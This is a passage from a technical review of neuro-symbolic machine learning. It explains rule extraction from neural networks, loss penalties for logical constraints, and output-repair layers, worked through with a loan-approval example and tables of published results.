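The explanation depends on the order in which features are released. Suppose an applicant has income 3 and debt 9, and either figure alone is enough for rejection. Releasing income first leaves "debt is 9" as the explanation, while releasing debt first leaves "income is 3". Both explanations are minimal and correct, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to fix. In images, Paul and colleagues found that releasing pixels from the top left to the bottom right leaves mostly pixels near the bottom in the explanation. They therefore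 released dark pixels and those near the edges first, which gave explanations that made more visual sense.

The proof takes a lot of computation. One test was to find the length of the shortest path from a character to a flag on a 5 × 5 grid, avoiding any ghosts. A small network with one layer of 128 units identifies what is in each cell, and a logic program works out the path. This division makes the explanation easier to compute. A solver first finds which cells determine the length of the path, an average of four or five of the 25. A second solver, Marabou, then explains how the network identified each of those cells.

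On a laptop, an explanation took an average of 8 minutes and 13 seconds and contained 1,617 of the image's 10,000 pixels. Explanations with a weaker guarantee, which covers only images close to the original, contained 1,033 pixels but took about 10 minutes. SHAP, a popular method that estimates each input's contribution, took one second for the same cells but gives no guarantee. Paul and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to solve the whole puzzle without a logic program, but these were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time.

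A formal explanation has perfect fidelity wherever its condition holds, while a LORE rule may not. But a list of 1,617 pixel values is hard to read as a rule. Even in the lender example, "income is 4.5" is much narrower than "income is below 5", and the wider range would need a separate proof, like the calculation for the box.

### Networks trained to yield a formula

An engineer who can still choose the network can pick one that makes rules easier to extract. *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) describes logic explained networks, which take concepts with values between 0 and 1 as inputs and produce a logical formula for each class. Such a network can make the decisions itself or serve as a surrogate trained on another network's outputs.

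One version starts with an entropy layer, which encourages the network to use few concepts. The layer has separate weights for each class. For a given class, let γⱼ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights leading out of concept j. The concept's share of attention is

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

where the sum runs over all concepts and τ is a setting called the temperature. If three concepts have γ values of 3, 1 and 1, their shares at τ = 1 are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. At τ = 0.5, they are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The network multiplies each concept by a weight based on its share. Training also penalises the entropy of the shares. Removing the weakest connections then leaves a short list of concepts for each class.

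The method builds the formula from a truth table. For each example the network assigns to the class, it marks each remaining concept true or false, usually by checking whether its value is above 0.5. It joins the results with "and", counts how often each combination occurs, and joins the most frequent ones with "or".

Applying a threshold can lose information. In the loan network, if income and debt are divided by 10 to scale them from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 reduces them to "income above 5" and "debt above 5".

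| Income above 5 | Debt above 5 | Applicants | Approved by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2,500 | 0 |
| no | yes | 2,500 | 0 |
| yes | no | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| yes | yes | 2,500 | 625 |

The most frequent combination among approvals gives "if income is above 5 and debt is not, approve", which is in effect the four-line surrogate and has the same fidelity, 93.75%. Adding the other combination would also approve 1,875 applicants whom the network rejects and lower the fidelity to 81.25%. Ciravegna and colleagues describe a refinement that adds a combination only if it improves accuracy on held-out examples, and this would probably leave it out. But no formula written with these two predicates (statements that are true or false of each input) can exceed 93.75%, because the last row mixes approvals with rejections and the threshold has discarded the information that separates them.

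Another version uses ReLU units and doesn't remove any connections, so the network keeps its full accuracy. For each example, it calculates the linear formula for the example's activation region, and the explanation includes only the inputs in that formula. An applicant with income 6 and debt 2 is in the region where the score is s − 3, so the explanation would be "income above 5". This explanation is false for someone with income 6 and debt 7, who is in a different region. Like any local rule, it has to include its region's condition.

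A third version allows each unit only a few inputs, typically two to nine, so every hidden unit has its own formula. Substituting these formulas into each other describes the whole network. This version is the most transparent but the least accurate, and the approximation errors add up from layer to layer.

### Rules over the filters of an image network

Logic explained networks need someone to supply concepts as inputs. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) instead searches for concepts among the hidden units of an ordinary image classifier. The paper applies this method to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears.

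The method reduces each grid to a single number, its overall size, and calls the filter "on" for an image if that number exceeds

0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

with both taken over the training images. This gives a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then looks for conditions that pick out each class. When a rule also covers images from other classes, the learner swaps the roles of the two groups and learns exceptions. A typical result is "the image belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless exception 1 applies".

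These are executed rules. The network still computes the filters, but the rules replace all its later layers. Fidelity to the original network measures how much replacing those layers changed the output.

To name a filter, the method uses photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. It takes the images that activate the filter most strongly and keeps only the parts where the filter responds. For each object, it calculates the share of the remaining pixels the object occupies and adds up these shares over the images. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user includes everything within 0.1 of the top score, filter 12 is named "cabinets1 door1". The rule above might then read "the image shows a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed". Because the score is based on pixel counts, it may favour large objects over small ones that affect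 the filter more.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of two to ten kinds of scene and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The rules were more accurate and more faithful than those of ERIC, an earlier system, and the rule sets were smaller. Accuracy and fidelity generally fell as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to the thresholds, which turn each filter's output into a one or a zero. This loses more information when each filter has to help distinguish more classes. With ten kinds of room, the original network was only 70% accurate, so the researchers learned the rules from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident.

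Training can reduce the loss by changing the filters. Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks so that only a few filters responded strongly to each class, which shortened the rule sets without reducing accuracy or fidelity. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) instead groups filters with similar responses before looking for rules.

Vision transformers, which now outperform convolutional networks on many image tasks, have no such filters. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore replace the final layer with a new one whose units have values between 0 and 1. During training, one penalty makes images of the same class produce similar values, a second pushes each value towards 0 or 1, and a third keeps most units off. The second penalty matters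 because rounding 0.98 to 1 loses much less information than rounding 0.55 to 1.

The resulting rules were 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer, which is unusual because extracting rules normally reduces accuracy. The new penalties also changed the network beneath the rules, so the result doesn't show that rules classify better than a neural layer. Because the rules come from a retrained network, a bank couldn't use this method to explain the network it already uses.

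### Rules from a language model

NEUROLOGIC extracts rules from a trained network of almost any type without retraining it. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, begin by choosing a layer and finding, for each unit and class, the threshold with the highest purity:

purity = share of the class's inputs at or above the threshold + share of all other inputs below it

A unit that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and one that does no better than chance has a purity of about 1. If a unit is above its threshold for 90% of sad tweets and 20% of other tweets, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The method keeps the purest units for each class as predicates. Each pattern of "on" and "off" that occurs in the class's training examples becomes a clause, which is a list of predicates joined by "and". The method joins the clauses with "or" to describe the class, and a decision tree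 learner then shortens the description.

Geng and colleagues compared NEUROLOGIC with an earlier method, CGXPLAIN, on small networks trained on four datasets: an artificial logic puzzle (XOR), two sets of breast cancer records (MB-ER and MB-HIST), and simulated telescope signals (MAGIC).

| Dataset | Fidelity, NEUROLOGIC | Fidelity, CGXPLAIN | Clauses, NEUROLOGIC | Clauses, CGXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
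| XOR | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| MB-ER | 92.7% | 94.7% | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MB-HIST | 92.0% | 89.1% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| MAGIC | 90.8% | 91.5% | 6.0 | 7.4 |

NEUROLOGIC's clear advantage is speed. On MB-ER it took 6 seconds, against almost 8 minutes for CGXPLAIN. Its clauses were also shorter on all four datasets. The paper's claim that NEUROLOGIC consistently has the fewest clauses is wrong for XOR. On MB-HIST, its rules were 90.7% accurate, but always predicting the more common type of tumour would be 91.3% accurate, because only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type.

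The larger test used a version of DistilBERT already trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. DistilBERT is a language model with six layers and about 66 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Rules over the units in the first layer were only 38.92% accurate, but accuracy rose with each layer and reached 80.58% in the last, almost equal to the model's own 80.59%. The last layer's rules had 114 clauses for the four emotions, with four to six predicates per clause on average.

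Geng and colleagues don't report fidelity for this test, and equal accuracy doesn't imply agreement. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of tweets could be wrong on different ones and disagree on nearly 39%. The true figure is probably much lower, since the rules use units from the model's own last layer. By that layer, the model has almost finished classifying the tweet, so the rules describe only the final step.

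### Names that fit only part of the time

A rule over hidden units is only as readable as the names of its units. In the loan network, each unit depends on one input, so "debt above 5" describes the debt unit exactly. Suppose training had produced the unit max(0, d − 0.2s − 4) instead. It switches on at a debt of 4 for someone with no income and at a debt of 6 for someone with income 10. The name "debt above 5" would still be right for 95% of applicants, but a rule using it would misdescribe the unit for the other 5%.

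Units in large networks can be much harder to describe with a single name. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, review evidence that networks represent more features than they have units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. A double name like "cabinets1 door1" indicates that a unit responds to more than one concept, but the reader can't tell whether a rule fired because of a cabinet or a door.

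Units are easier to name when their task is simple. In one *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) experiment, a network with three output units received 3 × 3 grids of handwritten digits, in which each digit stood for X, O or a blank. The researchers checked which digits each unit consistently responded to and named the units accordingly. With only three possible meanings, this check can cover every case.

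NeSyFOLD names each filter from a less representative sample, the images that activate it most strongly, but its rules treat the filter as on whenever it passes its threshold. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the threshold is 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95 times the mean, so a filter with evenly spread responses would be on for more than half of all images. A filter named "bathtub" after its ten strongest images might be on for thousands of others that contain no bathtub. Checking images just above the threshold as well would help show whether the name is reliable.

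NEUROLOGIC tests its names by hiding a word in a tweet and checking whether a clause that was true becomes false. In the first layer, the words that mattered most for sadness included "the", "of" and "at", mostly because of their position in the sentence. In the last layer, they included "sad", "lost" and "depression". This is better evidence than a correlation, because the change in the input caused the change in the clause. But when Geng and colleagues used such words to detect sadness directly, the F1 score was only 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. The units evidently respond to much that the words do not capture, so "the tweet contains a sad word" is an incomplete translation of the rule they follow.

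## Training a network with a penalty for breaking rules

The loan network still approves a few applicants with debt above 7. The most common way to reduce these approvals is to add a penalty for them during training.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a loan network, the loss normally measures how far the predictions are from the correct decisions in past cases. An engineer who wants to include a constraint adds a second term:

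total loss = task loss + w × rule penalty

The penalty weight w determines how much a violation counts relative to an ordinary mistake. The result is a soft constraint.

### Turning the lender's rule into a number

The penalty has to vary smoothly with the applicant's score, so a simple count of violations would not work. If training lowers the score from 2.6 to 2.5, the applicant still gets the loan and the count stays the same, which gives the algorithm no signal that the change was an improvement.

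Semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced, does this with probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. The loan network's score becomes an approval probability through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score minus 2. The probability is then 0.5 at the approval line. For the applicant with income 10 and debt 7.2:

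1. The score is 2.6, so the approval probability is sigmoid(0.6) = 0.646.
2. The rule requires a rejection, which has probability 1 − 0.646 = 0.354.
3. The penalty is −ln 0.354 = 1.04.

If training lowered the score to 2, the penalty would fall to 0.69, and at a score of 0 it would be 0.13.

For a rule about a single yes-or-no output, this penalty is the same as the standard classification loss for an example labeled "decline". The lender doesn't need to collect labels, because it can invent any number of applicants with debt above 7 and apply the penalty to all of them, including those in the thin triangle that past applications may have missed.

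The penalty never quite reaches zero, so it also affects applicants the network already rejects. Among the 3,000 hypothetical applicants with debt above 7, the 25 forbidden approvals account for about a fifth of the total penalty. Most of the rest comes from rejected applicants near the approval threshold. Penalizing them creates a useful safety margin but also lowers scores that were already acceptable.

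Another option is to penalise only the excess over 2, max(0, score − 2). This penalty is 0.6 for this applicant and 0 for everyone the network declines, so it doesn't push their scores further below 2. Comparisons such as "the score is below 2" are central to DL2, one of the rule languages that *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) covers.

### Choosing the penalty weight

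The weight matters most when the training data contradict the rule. Suppose past loan officers approved applicants like the one above. The total loss for this applicant is then −ln p − w·ln(1 − p), where p is the approval probability, and it is lowest at

p = 1/(1 + w)

With w = 0.1, the best p is 0.91, so the network still approves the loan. The best p falls below 0.5 only when w is above 1, and it is 0.25 when w = 3.

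This calculation assumes that training can set each applicant's probability separately. In practice, every change to the weights affects many applicants, so a large penalty can reduce accuracy. For example, training could remove all the violations by lowering the constant in the loan network's score from 1 to 0. But applicants with little debt would then need an income of 6 instead of 5, and 700 permitted applicants would lose their loans to prevent 25 forbidden loans. The steeper debt penalty, three points per unit instead of two, would block only about 183 permitted loans.

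Both changes bring the violation ratio to zero, and only the task loss pushes the network toward the one that harms its predictions less. The larger w is, the less the task loss counts. With a very large w, the network might decline almost everyone with high debt, and many others too.

Engineers usually train the network several times with different penalty weights and compare the results on separate validation data. Xu and colleagues tried weights between 0.001 and 1. They chose 0.005 for classifying images, 0.25 for predicting rankings and 0.5 for finding paths, so a weight that works for one task may be wrong by a factor of 100 for another. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, also found that the weight is hard to tune and has a large influence.

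If the validation labels contradict the rule, choosing the penalty weight by validation accuracy alone favors a weight too small to have much effect. The lender should therefore also measure the violation ratio at each weight, and choose the most accurate network among those with few enough violations.

### Rules about several outputs

Semantic loss is more useful when a rule connects several outputs. Its general form is

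semantic loss = −log Σ Π (probability of each output's value)

The sum runs over every combination of outputs that satisfies the rule, and the product runs over the outputs in that combination. This treats the outputs as independent.

In the alarm example, burglary has a probability of 0.6, earthquake 0.1, and at least one of them 0.64. Suppose a third network gives the alarm a probability of 0.3. The rule holds if there is both a cause and an alarm, or neither, so the probability that it holds is 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.444. The penalty is −ln 0.444 = 0.81.

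Training can reduce this penalty by raising the alarm probability or lowering the burglary probability. A small increase in the alarm probability raises the value of 0.444 by 0.28 times that increase, while an equal decrease in the burglary probability raises it by 0.36 times the decrease. The penalty therefore acts slightly more strongly on the burglary network, even if there was a burglary. Labels are needed to tell which prediction is wrong, because the rule only shows that the two disagree.

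Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on two tasks in which most combinations of outputs are invalid. In one, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some edges missing. In the other, it had to use each person's ranking of six types of sushi to predict how that person would rank four others.

| Share of test cases or labels | Paths, no penalty | Paths, with penalty | Rankings, no penalty | Rankings, with penalty |
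|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output satisfies the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole output is correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Individual labels are correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The penalty made valid outputs far more common but lowered accuracy on individual labels by about three percentage points. With the penalty, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. Another 41% of the paths were valid but wrong, because the rule only defines what counts as a path and can't identify the shortest one.

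These were small networks, and their tasks were deliberately difficult. The penalty helps much less on easier tasks with plenty of labels, because the network can learn the rule from correct labels, which already satisfy it. For handwritten digits, the rule was that each image belongs to exactly one class. With only 100 labelled images, applying the penalty to unlabelled images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With every image labelled, accuracy was 99.3% without the penalty and 99.4% with it. An older penalty that simply rewards confident predictions reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so even the large gain was not mainly due to logic.

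*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses language models to write the constraints for other networks. In one group of tests, semantic loss changed the average F1 score by at most 0.02, but it raised the score by 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, one of the most constrained tasks.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic replaces probabilities with degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Logic Tensor Networks use neural networks to assign a degree of truth to each basic statement, then combine these degrees with fuzzy versions of "and", "or" and "if". The penalty is usually 1 minus the degree of truth of the whole rule.

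Fuzzy logic has several versions of "if P then Q", and they can give considerably different results. Suppose P is "there is a burglary", with degree of truth 0.6, and Q is "the alarm sounds", with degree 0.3. The last two columns show how fast the rule's degree of truth changes as P or Q increases.

| Version | Formula | Degree of truth | Change with P | Change with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − P + PQ | 0.58 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
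| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − P + Q) | 0.70 | −1 | +1 |
| Gödel | Q if P > Q, otherwise 1 | 0.30 | 0 | +1 |

With Reichenbach's version, training lowers P slightly more than it raises Q, so the network may satisfy the rule by never predicting a burglary. With Łukasiewicz's, training changes both equally. With Gödel's, it changes only Q, so the rule can't correct a false burglary prediction.

Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's versions also have no effect once Q is at least as high as P. If both are 0.45, the rule counts as completely true, so training receives no signal from it. Reichenbach's version gives 0.75 in this case and still pushes training towards a lower P or a higher Q.

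Reichenbach's version belongs to product logic, in which "P and Q" has degree P × Q. *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, 2025) uses this logic to turn "if P then Q" into the penalty P(1 − Q), which is 0.42 here. For this rule, the degree of truth equals the probability in semantic loss, so the two methods differ only in the logarithm. The degree and the probability differ when a statement appears more than once. In product logic, "burglary or burglary" has degree 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84, but its probability is still 0.6.

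Fuzzy penalties can also depend on the rule's wording. Suppose a network gives each of three classes a value of 1/3, and the rule is that exactly one class is correct. With Łukasiewicz's operators, "at least one is correct, and no two are both correct" has a degree of truth of 1, but the equivalent "only the first is correct, or only the second, or only the third" has a degree of 0. Semantic loss is 0.81 for both wordings. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings on the handwritten digits, and neither gave a usable training signal.

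### Comparisons between penalties

In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) explain that a differentiable logic consists of a language for writing rules and a translation of those rules into loss functions. They note that existing logics vary so much in form and precision that they are hard to compare systematically.

Derkinderen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by implementing several logics in the same software. In one test, a network receives photographs of two handwritten numbers and has to predict their sum. They also tested a model with the rules of addition built in, so the network only has to read the digits. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs.

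| Method | One-digit numbers | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 97.5% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 97.3% | 83.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Product penalty | 97.4% | 88.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Gödel penalty | 97.5% | 87.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | 37.3% | 83.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Addition built in, with probabilities | 97.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 91.8% |

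The penalties helped somewhat with two-digit numbers, but none of them enabled the network to learn the longer sums. A network trained with a penalty still has to learn to add. The choice of logic mattered less than whether the model could use the rule to calculate its answer. However, the Łukasiewicz version was very unstable for single digits, with the middle half of its runs ranging from 15% to 93%.

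A test of whether networks could judge if 4 × 4 sudokus were valid gave a similar result. Average precision (guessing would score about 50% here) was 52.7% without logic, 50.7% to 58.3% with the various penalties, and 99.7% with probabilistic rules built in.

These results may underestimate the penalties, because Derkinderen and colleagues gave the penalty and the task loss equal weight instead of tuning w. They present the experiments mainly as a demonstration of their software. Once trained, a network with a penalty also runs as fast as an ordinary one, whereas the built-in rules took extra time for every prediction.

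### The cost of exact probabilities

Semantic loss can require a lot of computation. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 edges, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to mark them. Checking every combination at each training step would be far too slow.

The usual solution is to compile the rule into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the same probability. The compiler first rewrites the rule so that the alternatives in each "or" can't both be true and the parts of each "and" have no variables in common. It can then replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. For instance, "burglary or earthquake" becomes "burglary, or earthquake without burglary", which gives

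b + (1 − b)·e = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

A program compiles each rule into a circuit once. One pass through the circuit then gives the probability, and a second gives the gradients, which are the rates of change that training needs. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

Some rules need enormous circuits, and exact compilation is #P-hard in general. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks* (2023) notes that generating circuits, or calling a logical solver during training, often takes too long. Fuzzy penalties, which use continuous truth values, avoid compilation. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) reports that training with such a penalty was about as accurate as methods that call solvers and, with one exception, much faster.

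An engineer can also stop the compiler early and use the part of the circuit it has finished. This gives a lower bound on the probability, since it leaves out some of the combinations that satisfy the rule. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025), in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, show that even a very accurate bound can mislead training. Their example is the rule

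(not x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃)

with probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65 for x₁, x₂ and x₃.

| Circuit | Probability of the rule | Gradient for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.65175 | −0.175 |
| Lower bound | 0.6485 | +0.15 |
| Upper bound | 0.6535 | −0.35 |
| Average of the two bounds | 0.6510 | −0.10 |

The lower bound is within 0.004 of the true probability, but its gradient has the wrong sign, so training with it would raise x₁ instead of lowering it. Dierckx and colleagues therefore build a second circuit from the combinations known to violate the rule. Subtracting the probability of these combinations from 1 gives an upper bound, and averaging the gradients of the two bounds restores the correct sign in this example.

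They also prove a limit on the error of the averaged gradient. Here the limit is 0.25, so the true gradient must lie between −0.35 and 0.15. Because that range includes both signs, the limit doesn't guarantee that training moves in the right direction.

Dierckx and colleagues tested the method on Bayesian networks, which are probability models with an explicit structure, rather than on neural networks. With 150 seconds of compilation per rule, using both bounds gave a lower average error than using the lower bound alone on one dataset (pigs, 0.003 against 0.009) but a higher one on another (munin, 0.072 against 0.025). Training on exact circuits gave larger errors than both of these options on each dataset, partly because this approach had to leave out every rule that took more than ten minutes to compile.

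### Limiting a penalty to one region

Many constraints apply only to some inputs. Their general form is "if the input lies in region R, then the output must satisfy φ", where φ is a statement about the output. Ciravegna handles these by adding up each constraint's penalty only over the examples to which it applies. For the lender, R is "debt above 7" and φ is "decline", so the penalty is

−ln(1 − p) if d > 7, and 0 otherwise

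An applicant with income 8 and debt 6 adds nothing to this penalty, although changes to the shared weights may still affect the decision.

The effect of the weight w also depends on how the engineer averages the penalty. Only 3,000 of the 10,000 hypothetical applicants are in the region. Dividing the total penalty by 3,000 instead of 10,000 makes the average 3.3 times as large, which is equivalent to multiplying w by 3.3. Someone who copies a weight from another project needs to know how that project averaged the penalty.

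The lender's region is easy to use because debt is an input, and training can't change it. Regions that depend on the network are less reliable. If R were "both hidden units are on", training could reduce the penalty by shifting R's boundary to exclude an applicant, without changing the decision. The same can happen if R depends on a predicted concept, like "there is a red light in the photograph". One remedy is to treat membership of R as fixed when calculating the gradient, so the penalty acts only on φ. But if the concept prediction is wrong, the penalty will apply to the wrong inputs.

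### Penalties in language models

The simplest way to apply a rule penalty to a language model is to ask it yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is a mortgage a loan?" and 0.7 for "Is a mortgage a debt?". If the rule is that every loan is a debt, the answers satisfy it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73, and the semantic loss is 0.31. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could reduce this penalty, as it would for any other network.

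Rules about longer texts are much harder to enforce with a penalty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. The probability of each token also depends on the tokens before it, which violates the standard semantic loss's assumption that outputs are independent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work on a "pseudo-semantic loss" for models that generate text token by token, and on training language models to be logically consistent. It is unclear how well such penalties would work on the largest current models.

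Some recent work trains models to be consistent without a rule penalty. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) uses GPT-4 to generate consistent answers to differently worded versions of the same questions, then fine-tunes two smaller models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on those answers. This is easier to set up than a penalty because it uses ordinary fine-tuning and needs no formal rule. But the requirement appears only in the examples, so there is no penalty weight to adjust if the model remains inconsistent.

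### Rules that contradict each other

A second rule, that everyone with income above 9 must get a loan, would contradict the debt limit for an applicant with income 9.5 and debt 7.2. What training does with this applicant depends on how the engineer combines the rules:

- **One formula for both rules.** The probability of satisfying both is 0, so the semantic loss is −log 0, which is infinite. Training fails, but at least the engineer notices.
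- **A separate semantic loss for each rule.** With equal weights, the total penalty is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The applicant ends up on the approval line, and small influences from the training data decide the outcome. If the approval rule has three times the weight, the best p is 0.75, so the weights have settled a question of policy.
- **A separate product penalty for each rule.** The penalties are 1 − p for the approval rule and p for the debt rule. With equal weights they always add up to the same amount, so they have no effect on this applicant's score, and nothing alerts the engineer to the contradiction.

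Checking the rules for contradictions before training is safer. The lender's two rules both apply when income is above 9 and debt is above 7, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 hypothetical applicants. If the debt limit takes priority, the second rule should be "if income is above 9 and debt is at most 7, approve".

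## Forcing outputs to obey a rule

A penalty makes forbidden loans rarer, but a lender that must never make one has to enforce the rule on the final decision. For the loan network, one line of code applied to the output can decline every applicant with debt above 7. This changes only the 25 forbidden approvals, which are 0.25% of all decisions and 0.8% of approvals. It blocks no permitted loans, whereas removing the violations through training blocked between 183 and 700.

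The line creates a sudden jump. An applicant with income 10 and debt 7 scores 3, well above the approval threshold of 2, but an applicant with the same income and a debt of 7.01 gets nothing.

This is easy because the rule permits only one answer. A rule about several outputs usually permits more than one, and methods differ in how they select an answer and how long that takes.

### Finding the nearest permitted output

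Repair replaces an output that breaks a constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it. Buleshnyi and colleagues measure distance by the number of answers that change or, for numerical outputs, by the sum of the absolute changes. They use the solver RC2 to search for the nearest permitted yes-or-no output and the solver Z3 for numerical ones.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no outputs and the formula

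(not A or B or C) and (A or not B or C)

Suppose A means "the first reviewer approves the loan", B means "the second reviewer approves it" and C means "the case goes to a manager". The formula requires the reviewers to agree unless the case goes to a manager. If we write the values of A, B and C in order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula forbids 100 and 010 and permits the other six combinations.

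If the network predicts 100, there are three permitted outputs that differ from it in one place:

- 000, in which the first reviewer declines
- 110, in which the second reviewer approves
- 101, in which the case goes to a manager

All three comply equally well, and nothing in the formula shows which is true. A solver that only counts changes picks one arbitrarily.

The network's probabilities can break the tie. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.9, B 0.4 and C 0.45. If the outputs are independent, 101 has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.243, compared with 0.198 for 110 and 0.033 for 000. The most probable permitted output is therefore 101, which sends the case to a manager. This is a better guess than an arbitrary choice, but it relies on the same network that just produced an impossible answer.

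If the true answers always obey the rule, repair can't reduce the share of outputs that are entirely correct, because any output it changes already contained an error. It can still add errors to an output that was already wrong. For example, if the truth is 101 and repair turns 100 into 000, two answers are wrong instead of one. If the true answers sometimes break the rule, repair will also turn some correct outputs into wrong ones.

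Repairing a numeric output tends to move it exactly to the edge of the permitted set. If a network suggests loan amounts and the limit is 20,000, every suggestion above the limit becomes 20,000. After repair, a suggestion of 21,000 can't be distinguished from one of 90,000.

The main drawback is that the solver has to run for every output that breaks the rule, and no known method is fast for every formula. Buleshnyi and colleagues' solver handled all of their settings, but those settings had only 15 yes-or-no outputs. That makes 32,768 combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

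### Correcting outputs in a fixed order

A correction layer makes outputs obey a rule and does most of the computation in advance. Buleshnyi and colleagues describe two such layers, CCN+ for yes-or-no outputs and the Disjunctive Refinement Layer for numerical outputs. Both go through the outputs in a fixed order and change each one only as much as the earlier ones require.

CCN+ first turns each part of the formula into a rule for whichever output in that part comes last in the order. If the order is A, B, C, the reviewers' formula becomes "if A and not B, then C" and "if B and not A, then C". Given 100, the layer keeps A and B and changes C, so the case goes to a manager. The correction depends on the order.

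| Order | Correction of 100 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 101 | the case goes to a manager |
| C, A, B | 110 | the second reviewer approves |
| C, B, A | 000 | the first reviewer declines |

The engineer who chooses the order therefore also chooses among the three repairs, perhaps without noticing. Buleshnyi and colleagues use a technical criterion, putting the outputs that appear in the most clauses first, regardless of how reliable those outputs are.

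Processing outputs in order can also lead to a dead end. Suppose a lender has the rules "if the loan is express, pay it out today" and "if there is a home visit, don't pay it out today", and the order is express, visit, payout. If the layer accepted both an express loan and a visit, no value for the payout would satisfy both rules. Before training, CCN+ prevents this by combining pairs of rules that require opposite values for the same output. These two give "if the loan is express, there is no home visit", which the layer applies when it reaches the visit.

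The result always complies, but it may not be the nearest permitted output. Suppose the network predicts an express loan, a home visit and no payout today. Cancelling the express service would be enough to comply. But the layer keeps the express loan because it comes first, so it makes two changes instead, cancelling the visit and then adding a payout today. The bank then sends out money without the check that the network had recommended.

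The Disjunctive Refinement Layer does the same with numbers. "Disjunctive" refers to the "or" in rules such as "a loan must be at most 5,000, or the collateral must be worth at least as much as the loan." Suppose the lender also accepts at most 8,000 in collateral. If the loan comes first in the order, the layer combines the two rules and derives a maximum loan of 8,000.

Now suppose the network outputs a loan of 7,000 with collateral of 3,000. The loan is below 8,000, so the layer keeps it. The collateral must then be between 7,000 and 8,000, and the layer moves it to the nearer end, 7,000. The smallest repair would instead reduce the loan to 5,000, a change of 2,000 rather than 4,000. The layer would have made that repair if it had processed the collateral first.

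Both layers are differentiable, so an engineer can train the network with either one in place. Compiling the rules is difficult because eliminating an output from them can multiply their number. If ten rules push an output up and ten push it down, removing that output can replace those 20 rules with 100 new ones, and removing the next output may multiply them again. In Buleshnyi and colleagues' tests with ten numerical outputs, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer compiled with 20 clauses but timed out with 30. Exact repair was also more accurate than either layer.

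### Projecting onto a convex set

The nearest permitted point is much easier to find when the permitted points form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Many rules about numbers give convex sets, including budgets, upper and lower limits, and fixed totals. The collateral rule does not, because it permits a loan of 5,000 with no collateral and a loan of 8,000 with 8,000 in collateral, but not the point halfway between them.

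If the permitted outputs form a convex set that includes its boundary, exactly one of them is nearest to the network's output in straight-line distance. Moving the output to that point is called projection. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that does this at the end of any network.

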